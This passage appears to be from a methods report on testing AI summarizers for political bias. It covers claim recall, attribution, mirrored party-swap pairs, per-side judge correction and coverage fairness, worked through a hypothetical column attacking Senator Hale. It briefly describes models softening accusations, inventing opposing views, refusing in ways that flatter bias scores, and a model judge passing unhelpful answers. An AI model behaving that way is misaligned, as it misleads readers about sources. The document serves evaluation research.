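Stance runs from −1 (hostile) to +1 (favorable) for each person or policy, and intensity runs from 0 (none) to 3 (extreme). A negative intensity change means softening and a positive one means sharpening. The test counts additions and sorts them into opposing views, debates, corrections and background facts.

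The first two formulas resemble the unweighted ones that Ri and colleagues tested in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*. Their annotators marked at most one key point in each passage, which suits a short excerpt but would miss four of the transit column's five claims.

Recall should be calculated twice, once for only the summaries the model wrote and once with each refusal counted as zero. *Poli-Bias* shows why refusals matter. It swapped the countries in 61 invented conflict scenarios and scored how differently models treated the two versions, from 0 (alike) to 15. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest score for countries in conflict or tension, 2.87, partly because it often refused both versions. Excluding pairs with a refusal lowered Qwen3.5-122B's score from 4.96 to 3.56, so a test that discarded refusals would have made it look considerably more even-handed than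 it was.

### Scoring the transit-bill summary

Suppose the raters give a weight of 2 to the 40 bus routes, 1 to the bridge repair, and 3 each to the $200,000, "sold out" and the call to remove Hale. The weights total 12. The flawed 21-word summary then scores as follows.

| Measure | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claim recall, unweighted | At most 0.2 | One of the five claims survives, and only as "worry about bus service" |
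| Claim recall, weighted | 0.08 | Half the weight of the bus routes, or 1 out of 12 |
| Claim support | 0.67 | The column loosely supports two of the three statements |
| Attribution accuracy | 0 out of 2 | "Critics" replaces the columnist, and the "supporters" don't exist |
| Stance toward Hale | Missing | The column is hostile to Hale, but the summary never mentions him |
| Intensity change | −2 | An accusation of betrayal (3) becomes a worry (1) |
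| Additions | 1 | The supporters' view is invented |

The support score is generous, since a strict rater would also reject "discusses debate" because the column has one author arguing one case. Support would then fall to 0.33, and the summary would have two additions instead of one. The raters' instructions must specify whether a loose match counts.

Averaging the scores would hide what went wrong. The next table compares the flawed summary with two others, using unweighted recall.

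| Summary | Recall | Support | Attribution | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The flawed 21-word summary | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.29 |
| "The columnist says the transit bill funds bridge repair" | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| All five claims, stated as facts | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |

The summary with the highest average leaves out Hale altogether. If the average also gave one point for adding nothing and another for not refusing, its score would rise to 0.84. A developer who needs a single verdict could instead set a minimum for each measure and fail any summary that falls below any of them.

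### Comparing a mirrored pair

Suppose a model summarizes ten mirrored pairs of columns attacking Senator Hale, who is a Republican in one column of each pair and a Democrat in the other. Raters check whether each summary states the main accusation as strongly as the column does.

| Summaries that keep the accusation | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both | 4 |
| Only the one about the Republican | 4 |
| Only the one about the Democrat | 1 |
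| Neither | 1 |

Eight of the ten summaries about a Republican keep the accusation, compared with five of the ten about a Democrat, a difference of 30 percentage points. But the two versions had different results in only five pairs: four kept the accusation only for the Republican, and one only for the Democrat. If the model treated the parties alike, each of those five pairs would be equally likely to go either way. Five coin tosses split at least as unevenly as four to one 37.5% of the time, so ten pairs are too few to show a bias.

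With more pairs, the margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

where n is the number of pairs, b is the number in which only the accusation against the Republican survives, and c is the number in which only the one against the Democrat does. If 100 pairs gave the same proportions (b = 40, c = 10), the difference would be 30 points, give or take about 13. That would be good evidence of a bias.

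The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. Testing ten columns with ten senators' names each would produce 100 pairs, but a quirk in one column could affect ten of them. *Poli-Bias* handles this with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random set of scenarios, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. The spread of the results shows the uncertainty.

A test also needs a baseline, because a model can summarize the same column differently on two runs. In the example, the two versions got different results in half the pairs, and much of that could be random. *Poli-Bias* measured this inconsistency by rewording only the opening sentence of a prompt. Swapping the countries added 1.24 points to the difference for countries in conflict or tension, but it also added 0.57 for fictional and uncontested ones. For the Hale columns, a researcher could reword the first sentence without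 changing Hale's party, and also swap two invented parties.

The test should report recall of the main claim alongside the difference between the parties. If a model dropped the accusation from all 20 summaries, both would be zero, and the difference alone would make the model look even-handed.

### Checking a model judge on each side

A judge can make a fair summarizer look biased. Suppose a summarizer keeps the main accusation in 60% of its summaries of both left-leaning and right-leaning columns. When the accusation is present, the judge detects it 90% of the time in the left-leaning set but only 70% of the time in the right-leaning set (its sensitivity). When the accusation is missing, the judge correctly reports this 90% of the time in both sets (its specificity). The judge would then report that the accusation survived in 58% of the left-leaning summaries and 46% of the right-leaning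 ones.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction:

corrected rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With each side's own sensitivity, the formula gives 60% for both. But a researcher who checked the judge on a mixed sample would find an average sensitivity of 80%. Using that average would give corrected rates of 69% and 51%, which would widen the false gap from 12 points to 17.

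Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar problem when comparing two models' answers to exam questions. In biology, the judge Mistral Large was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma 3 than for Qwen 2.5, scoring 0.09 and 0.38 respectively on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using one correction for both models could make the worse model appear better, with high apparent confidence. Fiedler compared models rather than political sides, so checking each side separately is an extension of that result.

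The correction also becomes unstable when a judge is poor, because the formula then divides by a small number. If sensitivity and specificity are both 55%, the divisor is 0.1, so a one-point error in the reported rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate.

Checking a judge properly takes more human labels than most studies collect. If a judge has 90% sensitivity and specificity, and 60% of summaries actually keep the accusation, the method of Lee and colleagues implies that estimating that rate to within five points takes about 225 labeled summaries per side. This assumes that half of the labeled summaries keep the accusation and that the judge scores an unlimited number of summaries in the test itself. Xia and colleagues checked their slant labels on 100 texts in total.

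Judges of stance need the same check. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared the average score from three model judges with the average from three people on 100 responses, and found a correlation of 0.63. The researchers chose the kind of response on which the judges agreed least, so the judges may do better on ordinary text. But a single correlation across all the responses can't show whether the model judges were more accurate for one side than for the other.

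### Coverage-based fairness

When a summary combines many documents, a test also has to check how well the summary represents each side. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this with an entailment model, which estimates the probability that a document supports each sentence of the summary. The average of these probabilities is the document's coverage.

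The first of their two measures, Equal Coverage, applies to a single summary. It averages the absolute differences between each side's average coverage and the average for all documents, so a score of zero means perfectly even coverage. If a summary covers left-leaning documents at 0.6 and an equal number of right-leaning ones at 0.4, the overall average is 0.5, each side is 0.1 away from it, and the score is 0.1.

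Coverage Parity averages the signed gaps across a whole collection and drops the sign only at the end. If one summary favors the left by 0.1 and the next favors the right by 0.1, the gaps cancel and Coverage Parity is 0. If every summary favors the left by 0.1, it is 0.1. A system with poor Equal Coverage but good Coverage Parity writes lopsided summaries without consistently favoring one side.

Both measures can give a high score to a summary that says very little. A sentence that no document supports has zero coverage on each side, which is perfectly even. A vague sentence such as "People disagree about the bill" could also score well if documents on both sides support it equally.

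The results suggest that this happens in practice. On all four political collections of tweets and news, sentences picked at random from the documents scored as well as or better than every model on Equal Coverage. This is probably because few documents support any one of these sentences, so coverage is low on every side and the gaps are small. Researchers should therefore report claim recall alongside these measures.

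Li and colleagues checked Equal Coverage against human judgment on 25 sets of Amazon reviews. They chose reviews partly because untrained people find it easier to recognize a negative opinion than a left-leaning one. They report that Equal Coverage matched their definition of fairness better than an older measure, which compares each side's share of the summary with its share of the documents. This check doesn't show how well Equal Coverage works on political material. A follow-up, *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025), uses both measures.

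Zhang and colleagues count a side as underrepresented if its share of the summary is less than 80% of its share of the source. A side that wrote half the source text would need at least 40% of the summary. They recommend a strict threshold for political opinions and a looser one for product reviews.

### Developers' tests of even-handedness

Anthropic and OpenAI test whether their models treat political sides alike, but they test answers to requests rather than summaries. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts. Each pair approaches one topic from opposing sides, such as Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers separately for even-handedness, mention of opposing views, and refusals. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for even-handedness, at 97%, and Llama 4 scored lowest, at 66%.

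Anthropic treats opposing views as a sign that a model considers counterarguments, and Claude Opus 4.1 included them in 46% of its answers. This score would need to be reversed for summaries, where adding an opposing view makes the source seem more balanced than it is.

When grading even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer looked helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A similar judge might well pass "Debate over a transit bill" as a summary of the column.

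OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions. Each of its 100 topics has five questions, ranging from liberal and emotionally charged to conservative and emotionally charged. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults, including refusals, and gave each answer a combined score. The check for one fault, presenting a political opinion as the model's own, would work for summaries almost unchanged.

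OpenAI found that charged liberal questions reduced its models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. But the liberal and conservative questions differ in their facts and demands as well as their politics, so the result doesn't show that the models treat the two sides differently. For example, one liberal question about the border objects to "racist border militarization" while children die seeking asylum, and its conservative counterpart says the country "is being invaded" and proposes using the military.

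The table shows which of these designs include each step of the recommended procedure, and how far researchers have tested it.

| Step | Designs that include it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| State the purpose | None as a formal step | Recommendation only |
| Vary side, medium and intensity | Xia and colleagues (side), Zhang and colleagues (medium), OpenAI (side and intensity) | Tested separately, with very little extreme material |
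| Use mirrored pairs | *Poli-Bias*, Zhou and Tan; Anthropic uses opposing requests | Tested on legal analysis, older summarizers and requests for arguments |
| List the claims first | Ri and colleagues | Tested on short opinion passages, but not with a politically mixed panel |
| Score separately | Ri and colleagues (recall, support), Deas and McKeown (stance, intensity), Huang and colleagues (five fairness measures) | Tested in parts |
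| Count refusals | *Poli-Bias*, Anthropic, OpenAI | Tested on answers, not summaries |
| Check the judge on each side | None, apparently | The correction works in other settings; using it for each side is a recommendation |
| Report uncertainty | *Poli-Bias*, Xia and colleagues | Tested |

### Who decides which claims matter

Raters should weight a claim by its importance to the author's argument, whatever they think of it. Even then, their politics may affect the weights. Hale's supporters might give the bridge repair a 3 and the $200,000 a 1, the reverse of the weights above. The summary "The columnist says the bill cuts 40 bus routes but funds bridge repair, and urges voters to remove Hale" has a recall of 0.50 with the first set of weights and 0.67 with the supporters' weights.

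The test should report both figures. If one model beats another under both sets of weights, the disagreement over weights doesn't affect the conclusion. If the ranking reverses, readers should know that it depends on whose priorities they accept. A researcher could also ask the columnist which claims matter most, though she may play down her own concession.

### When raters disagree

Raters can settle some disagreements, such as whether the column says 40 routes or 14, by rereading the source. Xia and colleagues had their annotators resolve disagreements this way when checking factual accuracy.

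Raters may disagree about tone because each side reads the text differently. Suppose two conservatives think a summary softens a column and two liberals think it doesn't. Averaging their ratings would score the summary as half softened, which none of the four believes. The test should report each group's ratings separately and include at least two raters per group, so that readers can compare disagreement within and between sides.

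Raters who share the author's politics can also judge whether she would recognize her position in the summary. Few, if any, studies have used this check. Anthropic similarly wants Claude to be able to describe each side's views in terms that side would accept.

### Corrections, slurs and threats

The browser audit counted the corrected title of Anthony Fauci's book as a contradiction of the article. That is right for a test of faithfulness, but corrections should have their own category so that nobody mistakes them for inventions. If the columnist's $200,000 should have been $20,000, the scoring would work like this:

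- A summary that attributes the $200,000 to her gets full credit.
- A summary that silently changes it to $20,000 loses support and gains an addition.
- A summary that leaves the charge out loses recall, even though the charge is wrong.
- A marked note with the true figure costs nothing, and raters check its accuracy separately.

Without these rules, a model could earn a better score by hiding the columnist's mistakes.

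A summary should not lose points for describing a slur without repeating it, or for openly withholding a private person's name or address. When the source contains an ambiguous threat, a summary should fail if it hides the threat or presents it as certain.

Raters should know what they will be reading and be free to decline it. If most who decline come from one side, the researcher needs to recruit replacements from that side to keep the panel balanced on the most extreme sources.

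### How much length to allow

A summary's recall depends heavily on its length, so comparing a 30-word summary from one model with a 200-word summary from another is unfair. The simplest solution is to test every model at the same few lengths, such as 25, 50 and 100 words. If a browser doesn't let users set the length, the researcher can have people summarize some of the same sources at the length the browser chose, and use the recall of those summaries as a benchmark.

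The 23-word rewrite could serve as the benchmark for the transit column. Its recall is 0.6, compared with at most 0.2 for the flawed summary of almost the same length.

Longer summaries also have more room for mistakes. A summary with 20 statements and a support score of 0.95 still contains one unsupported statement, which could be a false accusation against Hale. The test should therefore report the number of unsupported statements per summary as well as the share.
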